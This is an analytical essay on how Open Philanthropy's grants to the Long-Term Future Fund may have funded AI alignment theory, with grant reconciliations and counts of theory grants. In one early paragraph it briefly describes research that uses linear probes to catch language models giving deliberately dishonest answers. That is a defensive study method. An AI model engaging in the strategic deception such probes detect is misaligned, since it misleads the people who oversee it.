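# Open Philanthropy's indirect funding of alignment theory through the Long-Term Future Fund

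## The two funders, the apparent split, and what would count as delegation

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Outside the AI companies, charitable foundations pay for much of the research on it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. It mostly picks its own grantees, but for some years it also gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small fund that ran from 2017 to August 2026. The LTFF chose its own grantees, often individuals working alone. Some of them did mathematical or philosophical work of a kind that Open Philanthropy seldom appeared to support directly.

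People can read that arrangement in three ways. Open Philanthropy may have used the LTFF to cover a field that its own staff were badly placed to judge. It may have backed the fund for other reasons and supported theory only as a by-product. Or it may not have meaningfully funded theory at all, because other donors to the LTFF paid for that work. Choosing between these readings requires some accounting and a clear definition of delegation.

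### Theory and experiment in alignment research

Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, done mostly without experiments on models. It includes theories of agency, abstraction and decision-making. In his work on natural abstractions, for example, John Wentworth studies when two learners that observe the same world must arrive at the same concepts. This matters for alignment because anyone who asks an AI system to protect a forest relies on it having a concept of "tree" close to the human one.

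In a toy case, someone flips a bent coin ten thousand times. Once a learner knows the coin's bias, the early flips give it no more information about the late flips, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. Now suppose another learner summarises the flips with a variable of its own that also makes the early and late batches independent. Given that variable, the two batches yield independent estimates of the bias, yet the estimates almost always agree. Independent quantities can only keep agreeing if neither varies, so the variable must already determine the bias, whatever else it contains. Checking this argument doesn't require training a neural network, but whether real networks meet its conditions is a further question.

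Empirical alignment researchers mainly run experiments on trained models. To study lie detection, for example, they record the numbers inside a language model while it gives honest and dishonest answers, and fit a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets. They then count how often the probe catches deception in situations they did not use for the fitting, which gives an error rate for the specific models and tests used. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, uses this method and is listed in Arb Research's yearly catalogue of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

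People who want more theory usually want assurance about systems that do not exist yet. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* the launch of Sequent, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team set up with Timaeus, an alignment theory startup. Its founders argue that the AI companies' empirical programmes "are unlikely to deliver a priori confidence" before anyone trains a superintelligent system. Ideally, they write, developers would prove a system safe in theory before building it. An error rate measured on today's models cannot provide that assurance by itself, and neither can a proof whose assumptions fail in practice.

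Plenty of work sits on the border between theoretical and empirical research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes Timaeus's method as building an idealised model of neural networks, deriving measurements from it, and applying them to real networks. The LTFF's grants include similar cases. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), an official list of the fund's grants, includes $3,273 to David Reber for "empirical and theoretical extensions" of a cautious learning agent that other researchers had designed. Anyone counting theory grants needs a rule for such cases, and the natural one is to classify each grant by the main method of the work, though titles alone are a weak guide to that method.

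### Who the funders are

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Most of the money it directs is theirs. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, counts 226 public AI safety grants by the organisation in 2025, worth about $400 million, and puts the LTFF at about $3 million a year. Both figures are best guesses from public information, but they differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so their exact values hardly matter. According to the digest, Open Philanthropy's successor usually finds grantees through its own research and less often through applications.

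The LTFF was one of four funds that EA Funds ran. EA Funds came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. Donors gave to a fund, and its managers chose who received the money, an arrangement called regranting. A sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), paid for community projects within effective altruism and shared several of Open Philanthropy's grants with the LTFF.

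When EA Funds announced a successor to the LTFF in 2026, it counted more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 a grant. Many institutional funders do not make grants that small, because vetting one costs nearly as much as vetting a grant of $1 million. EA Funds describes the LTFF's niche as early-stage, small and speculative projects. The 2021 list includes a grant of just $5,280 for technical support on a podcast, but also one of $200,000 for computing and salaries at a new research group in Cambridge.

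In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its departing lead explains that the fund relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began. The fund's remit was the long-term future in general, though in later years it mostly supported work on AI risk.

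### The claimed split

Roughly, the claim is that small funders pay for alignment theory and Open Philanthropy pays for experiments. Half of this claim appears in an appeal to donors. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* complains that many larger funders "restrict their focus to narrow, well-established research areas." It describes the LTFF as a home for "weirder" projects that others find too risky, and adds that most major funders have minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Since the appeal is meant to raise money, there was every reason to stress how irreplaceable the fund is. The complaint also mentions neither theory nor Open Philanthropy.

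Others criticise Open Philanthropy by name. The *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted the technical grants in the organisation's database into clusters, including "Empirical" and "Theory", and concluded that very few of them went directly to making systems aligned or controllable. In online discussion, some alignment researchers go further and say that Open Philanthropy underinvests in mathematics and philosophy to a damaging degree. The analysis took a few hours and classified most grants by name alone. A commenter pointed out that it also missed a good deal of technical field-building, which Open Philanthropy files under capacity building.

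Funding lists give the claim some support. For 2023 and 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports $700,050 in publicly announced funding for Timaeus from Manifund (a regranting platform), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which mostly distributes money from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn) and EA Funds. Open Philanthropy is not listed in that entry, but it is the only funder listed for Atticus Geiger's work on causal explanations of neural networks, with $737,000.

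But Geiger's programme aims to develop foundations for interpreting AI, which involves theory. Arb Research's 2025 edition lists the LTFF among the funders of sparse coding, a thoroughly experimental way of picking apart a network's internal signals. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) lists 21 areas for research proposals, including the "theoretical study of inductive biases", meaning the kinds of solution that training tends to favour. In the same document, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for work on conceptual clarity and for new "moonshots" on aligning superintelligence. So the funders differed in emphasis, with many exceptions on each side.

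The shared money is a bigger problem for the claim. McAleese (2023), in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, charted spending by the main funders and left Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF out of Open Philanthropy's column. By McAleese's estimate, about half of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, so counting both those grants and the LTFF's own grants would have counted the same dollars twice.

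That is the right choice for a chart of total spending, but it can create an apparent split between funders. Suppose a small fund gets half its money from one foundation and spends $50,000 on a theorist. The chart then shows $50,000 of theory spending by the fund and none by the foundation. The example is realistic, since Wentworth, whose theory of abstraction was discussed above, mentioned in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that the LTFF had paid for his current grant.

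Adding Open Philanthropy's share back in corrects the totals, but it doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy wanted to fund theory, tolerated it or never thought about it.

### Handing over a choice and keeping some influence

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens (Aghion and Tirole, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, 1997). Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, the board over the executives, and the executives over the company's divisions. Yet the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose, because the divisions know more. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and the LTFF's managers formed a chain of about the same length.

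Their model has a principal and an agent who must pick one project or none. The principal gets a profit B from the project she likes best. If the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, she can expect only a fraction of that, αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent's choices serve her aims. Neither party knows at the start which projects are good. With effort, the principal learns this with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal holds the right to decide, she picks her own favourite whenever she is informed, and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal if he has one. Before her costs of investigation, she can expect

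E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

For illustration, suppose B is 1 and the principal is busy, so E is only 0.1. Suppose also that the agent is well informed (e is 0.6) and close to her in outlook (α is 0.8). Her own choices then contribute 0.1 to the expected profit, and the agent's proposals contribute 0.43. About four fifths of the expected profit comes from decisions that the agent in effect made, although she could have overruled any of them.

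She might also give up the right to overrule the agent. She would lose some control, but he would work harder. He gains b when his own favourite project goes ahead and can expect βb when hers does. While she holds the right to decide, his knowledge helps him only when she is uninformed, so its marginal value to him is (1 − E)·b. Once the decision is his, that value becomes (1 − βE)·b, which is larger whenever their preferences differ (β below 1). With E at 0.5 and β at 0.6, his incentive to find good projects rises from 0.5b to 0.7b. Such an arrangement would clearly be useful to a foundation that cannot judge mathematical research.

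A principal who has given up the right to make a decision can still influence it. She can choose an agent who thinks as she does. Aghion and Tirole note that recruitment, training, career paths and rules about permitted actions can also bring the two parties into closer agreement. She can also share information. In their model, the party without the right to decide reports some of what it has learned, and an agent who has learned nothing himself will follow a useful suggestion. The agent then has formal authority while the principal has real authority, the reverse of the shareholders' position.

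A charitable funder can also influence a fund's managers without instructing them, because they know it will decide whether to give more money next year, even if they make every decision about this year's. EA Funds described a mild form of this pressure in its 2023 organisational update. Some fund managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or the Open Philanthropy official who evaluated it thought necessary.

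Aghion and Tirole's model has one principal, but the LTFF had many donors. By their reasoning, this tends to give the fund more control, because when several owners share the benefit of checking up on an agent, each has less reason to do it. It is less clear how far this held for Open Philanthropy, since a donor that supplies nearly half the money keeps most of the motive to check.

### Four relations between a funder and an intermediary's theory grants

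The closest relation to delegation is commissioning, where the funder decides that it wants theory and pays an intermediary to find or administer theory grants. The intermediary may choose among theorists but cannot spend the money on anything else.

A funder delegates an area when it knowingly pays an intermediary to cover that area, partly because it wants the area covered, and lets the intermediary choose the grants. A foundation that supports a general fund for several reasons can still be delegating theory if one of those reasons is to have theory covered.

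Incidental support looks the same as delegation to the grantee. The money reaches theory through the intermediary, but supporting theory was not part of the funder's reason for giving. The funder may have wanted to help young researchers, or to keep a second grant-maker operating, and some of the beneficiaries turned out to be theorists. The funder may even know this and not object.

A funder abstains from an area when it decides against supporting it and does not arrange for others to support it with the funder's money. It might avoid the intermediary altogether, or give on condition that its dollars go elsewhere. Such a condition can have little effect because money is fungible, meaning that money given for one purpose frees other money. If a foundation's restricted grant pays for all the fund's experiments, other donors' money can move into theory. The foundation has still abstained, though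 with less effect than it may have hoped.

A gap in Open Philanthropy's portfolio does not by itself prove a policy of abstention. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has warned that a rejection reveals nothing about the reason for it, since the organisation turns down most of what it sees, for all sorts of reasons. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants there, offered an explanation unrelated to theory. His team had too few grant-makers and struggled to hire more, and when it looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Both men were defending their employer's record, but an understaffed team would leave gaps whatever it thought of theory.

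### Five tests

Five questions separate these relations, and different kinds of evidence answer them.

Grant records can partly show whether Open Philanthropy's money reached alignment theory. The fund pools its donations, so unless a donor attached restrictions, the sensible reading is that every donor helped fund every grant. It is still unclear which grants count as theory and how much they totaled.

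Delegation requires the funder to know that the LTFF sometimes backed theorists, but not to know about each grant. EA Funds wrote that Open Philanthropy as an organisation had "limited visibility" into its activities, while certain Open Philanthropy employees had a great deal because they held posts at both. A funder that first learns of the theory grants from a year-end report did not delegate them that year, though it may do so when it renews its funding.

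The hardest question to answer is whether theory was part of the funder's reason for giving, since funders seldom publish all their reasons and may not have sorted them out even privately. A useful test is whether the funder would have given less if the fund had announced that it would make no more theory grants. If so, theory was part of the reason.

Stated purposes help, but they are often broad. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement*, Claire Zabel, the head of the Open Philanthropy team that worked on growing the community, says that her team aimed to enlarge the pool of people able to work on problems such as existential risk, not to make direct progress on those problems. If a grant were made purely for that purpose, any support it gave to theory would be incidental, even if every recipient were a mathematician. In the 2023 update by EA Funds, however, Zabel also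 writes of encouraging other grant-makers in order to "guard against our own potential blindspots". That is nearer to delegation, because a funder that pays others to see what it misses is handing over judgement, and theory could be among the things it misses. But without some sign that the funder had theory in mind, the remark could apply equally well to many other neglected subjects.

EA Funds reports that Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund came with "minimal restrictions". Such terms give a fund formal authority over its choices but not necessarily real authority, because shared staff, informal advice and worry about renewal can all influence what it chooses. Grants that the fund made although Open Philanthropy would have turned them down would be stronger evidence of independence. Grants that it dropped for fear of Open Philanthropy's opinion would be evidence against it.

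*Would the grants have been made without the money?* A fund that loses a donor raises its funding bar, the rating a proposal must reach, and the proposals just above the old bar drop out. Theory grants would have depended on Open Philanthropy's money if the managers rated them near the bar, and much less if they rated them at the top. It also matters whether another funder would have stepped in. Wentworth had heard in 2023 that the LTFF could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make, which suggests that at least in that year some good proposals depended on marginal donations.

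Unlike the others, this last question is about how much difference the funder made, and the answer hardly bears on whether the funder was delegating. A funder can delegate an area carefully and change nothing because other donors would have covered it anyway, or can support an area by accident and keep it going.

| Relation | Money reached theory? | Funder knew? | Theory part of its reason? | Fund free to choose? | Grants would have failed without it? |
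|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only among theory grants | Usually |
| Delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Incidental support | Yes | Either | No | Yes | Either |
| Abstention | No | Yes, it decided to stay out | No | Not to spend this money on theory | No |

The question about reasons matters a lot because its column is the only one in the table that differs between delegation and incidental support with full knowledge.

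Suppose a foundation gives $1 million, without conditions, to a fund that has another $1 million from small donors. It gives the money because it wants somebody to find promising people early in their careers. The fund makes four theory grants of $50,000 each. The foundation's programme officer, who sits in on the fund's meetings, hears about all four beforehand and raises no objection. The fund's managers rated one of the four near the top of their list. The other three barely met the fund's standard, and no other funder wanted them.

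Open Philanthropy knew that its money was reaching alignment theory, and the Long-Term Future Fund was free to choose its own grants. Three of the four grants would not have been made without the foundation's money. But the foundation was paying the fund to find talented people, and would have given the same $1 million to a fund that backed only experimenters. Its support for theory was therefore incidental, though it funded $150,000 of theory work that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

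A year later the programme officer recommends renewal in a memo, noting that the fund covers mathematical work the foundation's own staff cannot assess and that losing this coverage would be a reason to give less. The foundation renews on that basis, so it is now delegating when the fund makes four more grants just like the old ones.

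## Tracing the grants from Open Philanthropy to the fund

Unlike the foundation in that example, Open Philanthropy usually gave one sum to two funds, the LTFF and the EAIF, and published only the total. Estimating what the LTFF received requires combining the published grants with what the fund's own managers wrote about its income, though the two sources seem at first to disagree.

### The published awards

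Between October 2021 and January 2025, Open Philanthropy made eight published awards to EA Funds or to the EAIF alone. Several were pairs of grants that it announced together.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Could it pay for LTFF grants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $500,000 | Regranting by the EAIF | No |
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 over two years | Regranting by both funds | Yes |
| August 2022 | $573,000 | Operating expenses | No |
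| September 2022 | $4,929,000 | Regranting by the EAIF | No |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | Regranting by both funds, with $150,000 for operations | Yes |
| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Regranting by both funds, and operations | Yes |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | Regranting by both funds, and operations | Yes |
| January 2025 | $602,000 | Operating expenses | No |

Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* gives the award date of the $7,783,000 grant, and EA Funds also recalled a "sizable grant" from that month. The date of the $3,150,000 grant comes from Good Ventures' notice of the next award, *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)*, which mentions support in February 2023. Good Ventures specified how much of the $3,150,000 would cover operating expenses, while Open Philanthropy wrote only that "some" of it would.

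Two of the awards could not have paid for any LTFF grant, because Open Philanthropy gave them to the EAIF alone. The $500,000 award went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity from which EA Funds had spun out, and Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* dates it to October 2021. The $4,929,000 award, recommended in September 2022, went through the same charity, so anyone searching the grants by recipient can easily miss it. It belongs in the table because it explains much of the apparent discrepancy between the grants and the fund's own figures.

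Open Philanthropy may have made one more award to EA Funds, in November 2022. When it announced the $602,000 for operating expenses, which Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* dates to January 2025, it said the money followed its "November 2022 support". No published award to EA Funds has that date. One page of Good Ventures' *Grants Database* shows fourteen awards from November 2022, all to other recipients, and Open Philanthropy's community-building grants for that year list EA Funds and the EAIF only in February, August and September.

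The November award is most likely the $573,000 grant that Good Ventures dates to August 2022. Open Philanthropy gave that money for the same purpose as the 2025 award, mainly the salaries of staff who handled technology and grant logistics. The three-month difference could be a lag between award and payment, or an error. If there was a separate award in November, it was probably also for operations and would hardly affect the sums below.

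Otherwise the list looks complete. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* counts seven awards to EA Funds from Coefficient Giving. The table also has seven, not counting the October 2021 award, whose formal recipient was the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy also gave the Centre $5 million in 2018 to set up "a new Effective Altruism fund", but according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*, this was a separate fund under Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy.

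The four awards for both funds and the 2025 operating award total $19.9 million, or $20.5 million with the August 2022 operating award. At least $1.3 million of the larger total was for operations, so the LTFF's grantees could have received at most $19.2 million, and only if the EAIF had received nothing from the shared awards.

### Why the totals do not give the LTFF's share

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures published how the two funds divided the shared awards. The $7,783,000 came as two grants, possibly because EA Funds belonged to two legal entities, Effective Ventures Foundation in the UK and its American counterpart. That would also explain why the $602,000 for operating expenses came as two grants, which can't have been one for the LTFF's grantees and one for the EAIF's. Even if the $7,783,000 was split into one grant for each fund, the two amounts remain unpublished.

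An even split would be a guess, and the EAIF's separate $4.9 million makes that guess less reliable. Open Philanthropy may have given the EAIF this extra money because the LTFF had received more of the shared money, or because it preferred to give the EAIF more.

### What the fund's managers wrote

In the summer of 2023, when EA Funds was trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, its staff described the LTFF's income in three places. The report *April 2023*, which covers the LTFF's recent grants, states that Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In a fundraising post, fund manager Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, put Open Philanthropy's share at 40% for the LTFF and 84% for the EAIF (Linch, 2023). The organisational update by EA Funds stated, without giving a percentage or period, that most of the LTFF's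 funding had come from other sources.

These statements are compatible, since 40% and 45% are both less than half. Both figures are a little below McAleese's estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the LTFF's money. The 45% figure comes from Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF at the time, and the 40% figure comes from Zhang and Parikh. Neither document explains how its percentage was calculated, so the gap may only reflect different ways of counting. For example, $4.8 million is 40% of $12 million and about 45% of $10.7 million.

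In 2022, most of the EAIF's money came from Open Philanthropy, a far higher share than at the LTFF, which had many other donors.

### Checking the percentages against the grants

Linch also gave the amounts that the funds paid out in 2022: $12 million by the LTFF and $13 million by the EAIF. If the percentages apply to those payouts, Open Philanthropy's contribution for the year was

0.40 × $12 million + 0.84 × $13 million = $4.8 million + $10.9 million = $15.7 million.

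With 45% for the LTFF, the amount is $16.3 million. The February 2022 award was less than half of either amount, and Open Philanthropy meant it to cover two years.

The September 2022 award to the EAIF accounts for most of the discrepancy. Together with the February award, it brings the published regranting money for 2022 to $12.7 million, which leaves $3.0 million to $3.6 million unexplained.

Timing could account for the remainder. The February 2023 award included $3.0 million for regranting, which EA Funds may have counted towards 2022, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had promised it before the year ended. If so, the published total becomes $15.71 million, within about $8,000 of the $15.72 million that the 40% and 84% figures imply. The match is this close partly by luck, because if Linch rounded the payouts to the nearest million and the shares to the nearest percent, the implied total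 could be anywhere from $15.0 million to $16.5 million. Neither organisation has published this reconciliation or confirmed that the 2023 money counted towards 2022.

The payout figures may also be too high. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF paid out $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, and that it spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. At that rate, about $2 million of the total fell in March and April 2023, so the fund is unlikely to have paid out much more than $10 million in 2022. In the comments under the organisational update, Parikh, who posts as calebp, also put the LTFF's grants for the year at about $10 million, and thought that the EAIF's figure was similar. Linch may have counted grants by the date of approval or used a slightly different twelve-month period.

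The choice of payout figures makes a large difference:

| Assumed 2022 payouts | Open Philanthropy's money in the LTFF (40% to 45%) | Its money in the EAIF (84%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF $12 million, EAIF $13 million | $4.8 million to $5.4 million | $10.9 million | $15.7 million to $16.3 million |
| $10 million each | $4.0 million to $4.5 million | $8.4 million | $12.4 million to $12.9 million |

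If the lower payout figures are right, the two regranting awards of 2022 cover the payouts without any money from 2023. But this works only if Open Philanthropy paid nearly all of the two-year February award in the first year. If only half arrived in 2022, the money available was $8.8 million, which again leaves a gap of more than $3 million.

Finally, the percentages may describe income, in which case it would be wrong to multiply them by payouts. Both statements refer to the share of the fund's "funding", and a fund can raise money in one year and spend it in the next. If the LTFF raised $9 million in 2022 and drew on savings for the rest of its grants, 40% would mean $3.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF had $992,870.53 in reserve on 3 July 2023, about one month's spending, so it may well have been running down savings. But this can't be tested without its income for 2022 or its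 reserves at the start of that year.

Only the missing award is certain. The fund's own report and Parikh separately provide good evidence that the LTFF paid out nearer $10 million than $12 million, but the EAIF's lower figure is based on a passing remark. The funds may also have counted some 2023 money towards 2022, or calculated the shares from income, but these explanations are still guesses.

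### A rough total for the LTFF

The same figures suggest roughly how the funds divided the shared awards. Under the higher payout figures, the EAIF needed about $6.0 million beyond its own September award, and the LTFF needed $4.8 million. Together, these amounts almost exactly match the regranting money in the February 2022 and February 2023 awards, with 44% going to the LTFF. Under the lower figures, the EAIF needed about $3.5 million from the February 2022 award and the LTFF needed $4.0 million, slightly more than half of that award. A roughly even split, previously only a guess, is therefore consistent with both sets of figures.

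The December 2023 award is easier to divide between the funds because it seems to have paid for Open Philanthropy's matching of other people's donations. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* does not mention the match, but an update posted that month under calebp's announcement put the matching money at $3.5 million for the LTFF and $1.3 million for the EAIF. The total of $4.8 million is close to the $5.03 million awarded.

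If the LTFF received $4 million to $5.4 million for 2022, about half of whatever remained of the February and May 2023 awards, and $3.5 million from the match, its total from Open Philanthropy was $10 million or $11 million. The total could be as low as $7.5 million if the LTFF got none of the remaining 2023 money, or about $14 million if it got all of that money. Since the LTFF made just under $35 million of grants over its whole life, Open Philanthropy probably supplied around 30% of the money. That is noticeably less than its share in 2022, because the fund ran for years without Open Philanthropy's support.

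### Who paid the running costs

Open Philanthropy also paid for the staff and systems that got the money to grantees. EA Funds wrote in August 2023 that Open Philanthropy had covered its entire operations budget over the previous year, which calebp put at about $700,000 a year. The published grants of $573,000 in August 2022 and $150,000 in February 2023 total $723,000, close to that figure.

According to Linch, 60% to 80% of the budget went to the operations team of Effective Ventures, which disbursed the grants and handled legal and technical work. The rest paid for Parikh's salary of about $100,000 plus benefits, for contractors, and for fund managers at $60 an hour, though many fund managers worked for free. Open Philanthropy employees who also worked for EA Funds were volunteers, so their time isn't in the budget.

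The four funds shared these costs, but the LTFF and EAIF accounted for the vast majority. Linch later suggested that donors to each of these two funds cover half of an expected $800,000 a year. If the LTFF was responsible for half of the $700,000, Open Philanthropy's support for it in 2022 was about $350,000 more than the regranting money alone, an increase of less than 10%.

The operating grants helped theorists more than the table suggests, though none of the money went to them directly. Because Open Philanthropy paid the running costs, EA Funds could pass on every dollar that the public donated. Linch estimated that if donors had to pay for operations, only 94% to 97% of their donations would reach grantees. By that estimate, the operating grants freed 3 to 6 cents of every other donor's dollar for grants, including theory grants.

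Open Philanthropy was still paying for operations in January 2025, more than a year after its last published award for regranting. That money, like the 2022 operating award, was mainly for salaries.

### The fund's other donors

The largest other donor on record is Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In spring 2021, EA Funds reported that the LTFF had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and could spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021. To help fill the gap, it had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million.

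Tallinn's gift in that round was smaller, at $675,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *July 2021* that the money had arrived. For the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $1,417,000 from him for the LTFF, but warns that some of the listed grants might fall through for logistical reasons. If both gifts went ahead, Tallinn gave the fund about $2.1 million in a year, about 1.5 times what it had spent in 2020.

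The two funders also agreed to share the cost of at least one grant. When the LTFF gave $200,000 to David Krueger's research group in Cambridge, it arranged for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to repay it the first $120,000 of whatever that fund decided to give Krueger. Tallinn's gifts in the first half of 2021 included $1 million for Krueger's group, more than enough to trigger the repayment. If the LTFF was repaid, it had $120,000 from another funder to spend again, though no one had donated that money to the LTFF.

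Members of the public gave regularly but in smaller amounts. In 2023 EA Funds expected the LTFF to receive about $120,000 a month in donations, or $1.4 million a year. Donations had fallen over the previous year, which EA Funds attributed partly to losses in cryptocurrency and technology shares.

If Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to 45% of the fund's $10 million to $12 million in 2022, other sources supplied $5.5 million to $7.2 million. Tallinn's gift from late 2021 and a year of public donations at the 2023 rate account for only $2.9 million of that. Larger public donations before the decline, savings from 2021 and donors the fund did not name must have covered the rest.

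Open Philanthropy published no award that could have paid for the LTFF's grants before February 2022. As far as the published record shows, the $35,000 that the LTFF gave John Wentworth in the spring of 2021 to test his ideas about natural abstractions therefore came from other donors.

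## Counting the fund's theory grants

The LTFF's public reports can be used to estimate how much the fund gave to theory from 2022, when Open Philanthropy's money began to reach its grantees. The main report covers January 2022 to April 2023. In those 16 months the fund recommended $13.0 million in grants and paid out $12.16 million across 327 grants. Bergal and colleagues listed most of these grants in a table that gives the grantee, amount, month and a short summary. The table has no column for subject or method, so anyone measuring theory's share has to read about 260 summaries and decide which describe theory.

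### Two rules

Under a narrow rule, a grant is for theory if its summary names a theory of agency, abstraction, optimisation, decision-making, corrigibility or formal alignment. A corrigible AI system doesn't resist correction or shutdown. Researchers in formal alignment try to define mathematically a goal that even a very powerful system could safely pursue. Few people in the field would dispute that these subjects are mostly theoretical.

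A wide rule adds subjects on which theorists and experimenters both work:

- Shard theory is an account of how the rewards a system receives in training shape the values it ends up with.
- Researchers on modularity ask why neural networks divide into parts that work largely independently.
- Singular learning theory uses geometry to explain which solutions a network settles on during training.
- Value learning is the study of how a machine could work out what people want.

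The wide rule also includes fellowships and mentoring schemes that lean towards theory.

Both rules classify grants by subject because the summaries rarely describe the method, which would be the better guide. Two people who apply the rules separately should produce similar lists. Both rules exclude any grant whose summary plainly describes experiments on trained models, even if the summary also mentions a theory.

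### The narrow count

Fifteen grants in the table meet the narrow rule.

| Grantee | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $180,000 | Applications of natural abstraction |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | The learning-theoretic agenda, which uses the mathematics of learning to define what a capable and aligned agent would be |
| Daniel Herrmann | $64,000 | Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about |
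| Tamsin Leake | $30,000 | Formal alignment and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are |
| Zhengbo Xiang | $30,000 | A research agenda on corrigibility |
| Matt MacDermott | $24,000 | Agent foundations |
| Johannes C. Mayer | $24,000 | Turning intuitive ideas such as goals and wanting into concepts that apply to computational systems |
| Matthias Georg Mayer | $24,000 | Describing computational systems so that meaningful concepts can be found in them |
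| Steve Petersen | $20,815 | The foundations of agency |
| Anonymous | $14,019 | Articles on agent foundations, language models and alignment |
| Alfred Harwood | $11,000 | Alternatives to maximising a simple average, applied to decision theory and AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | $10,000 | A retreat on whether agents have reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do |
| Alex Altair | $8,000 | A framework for optimisation |
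| Iván Godoy | $6,000 | Study and research, tentatively on agent foundations |
| Viktoria Malyasova | $4,400 | Study of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose models of the world are incomplete |

The theory grants total $550,234, or 4.5% of the money the fund paid out. Wentworth received a third of this total, and the three largest theory grants make up more than three fifths of it. The average theory grant was about $37,000, almost the same as the average for the whole fund.

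All fifteen theory grants together came to less than the $628,000 the fund spent on four grants for mostly experimental projects. One of those four was $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, which set out to build general tools for interpreting AI models. Another was $115,411 to a team under Alexander Turner that studied how to change a trained model's behaviour by intervening on its internal signals.

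Several entries in the table of theory grants are debatable. A stricter reader might exclude Kokotajlo's retreat, which the fund described as being on a "decision-theory / cause-prioritisation topic", and both Mayer grants, whose summaries don't include the word "theory". That would lower the total to $492,234, or 4.0%. A more generous reader might instead add $47,074 for Samuel Brown's work on how inferring a person's goals interacts with keeping their choices open, and $30,000 for Andrey Tumas's "conceptual/theoretical research" on making a system's model of the world interpretable. That would raise the total to $627,308, or 5.2%. The narrow share is therefore roughly 4% to 5% on any reasonable reading of the public summaries.

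The amounts measure what the fund committed, which can differ from how much theory the money supported. Kosoy's $100,000 paid half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long associated with alignment theory, paid the other half. The whole grant is counted in April 2023, although most of the work it paid for came later. Malyasova's grant funded preparation for a training programme, so it supported a possible future theorist more than new theory.

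### What the wide rule adds

| Category | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Alexander Turner $220,000, David Udell $100,000, Logan Smith $40,000 | $360,000 |
| Modularity | Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues $125,000 and $72,560, David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi $26,342 | $223,902 |
| Value learning | Charlie Steiner $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Singular learning theory | Liam Carroll $8,000 | $8,000 |
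| Fellowships and mentoring | PIBBSS $180,200 and $100,000, a mentorship programme in alignment theory $3,600 | $283,800 |

These grants raise the total to $1,475,936, or 11.4% of the money recommended. I compare it with money recommended because it includes Turner's $220,000 grant, which the fund had approved but not paid when the report came out. Without that grant, the total is $1,255,936, or 10.3% of the money paid out.

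Turner's grant is also hard to classify by main method, because it was a year's stipend for both shard theory and mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a trained network do). His earlier grants were more clearly theoretical. The fund gave him $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI designs would seek power over their environment, and another $30,000 in 2021 to formalise the problem of avoiding unwanted side effects. But by early 2023 he was leading the experimental project on steering models, so his past work doesn't show how he would have divided the year between theory and interpretability.

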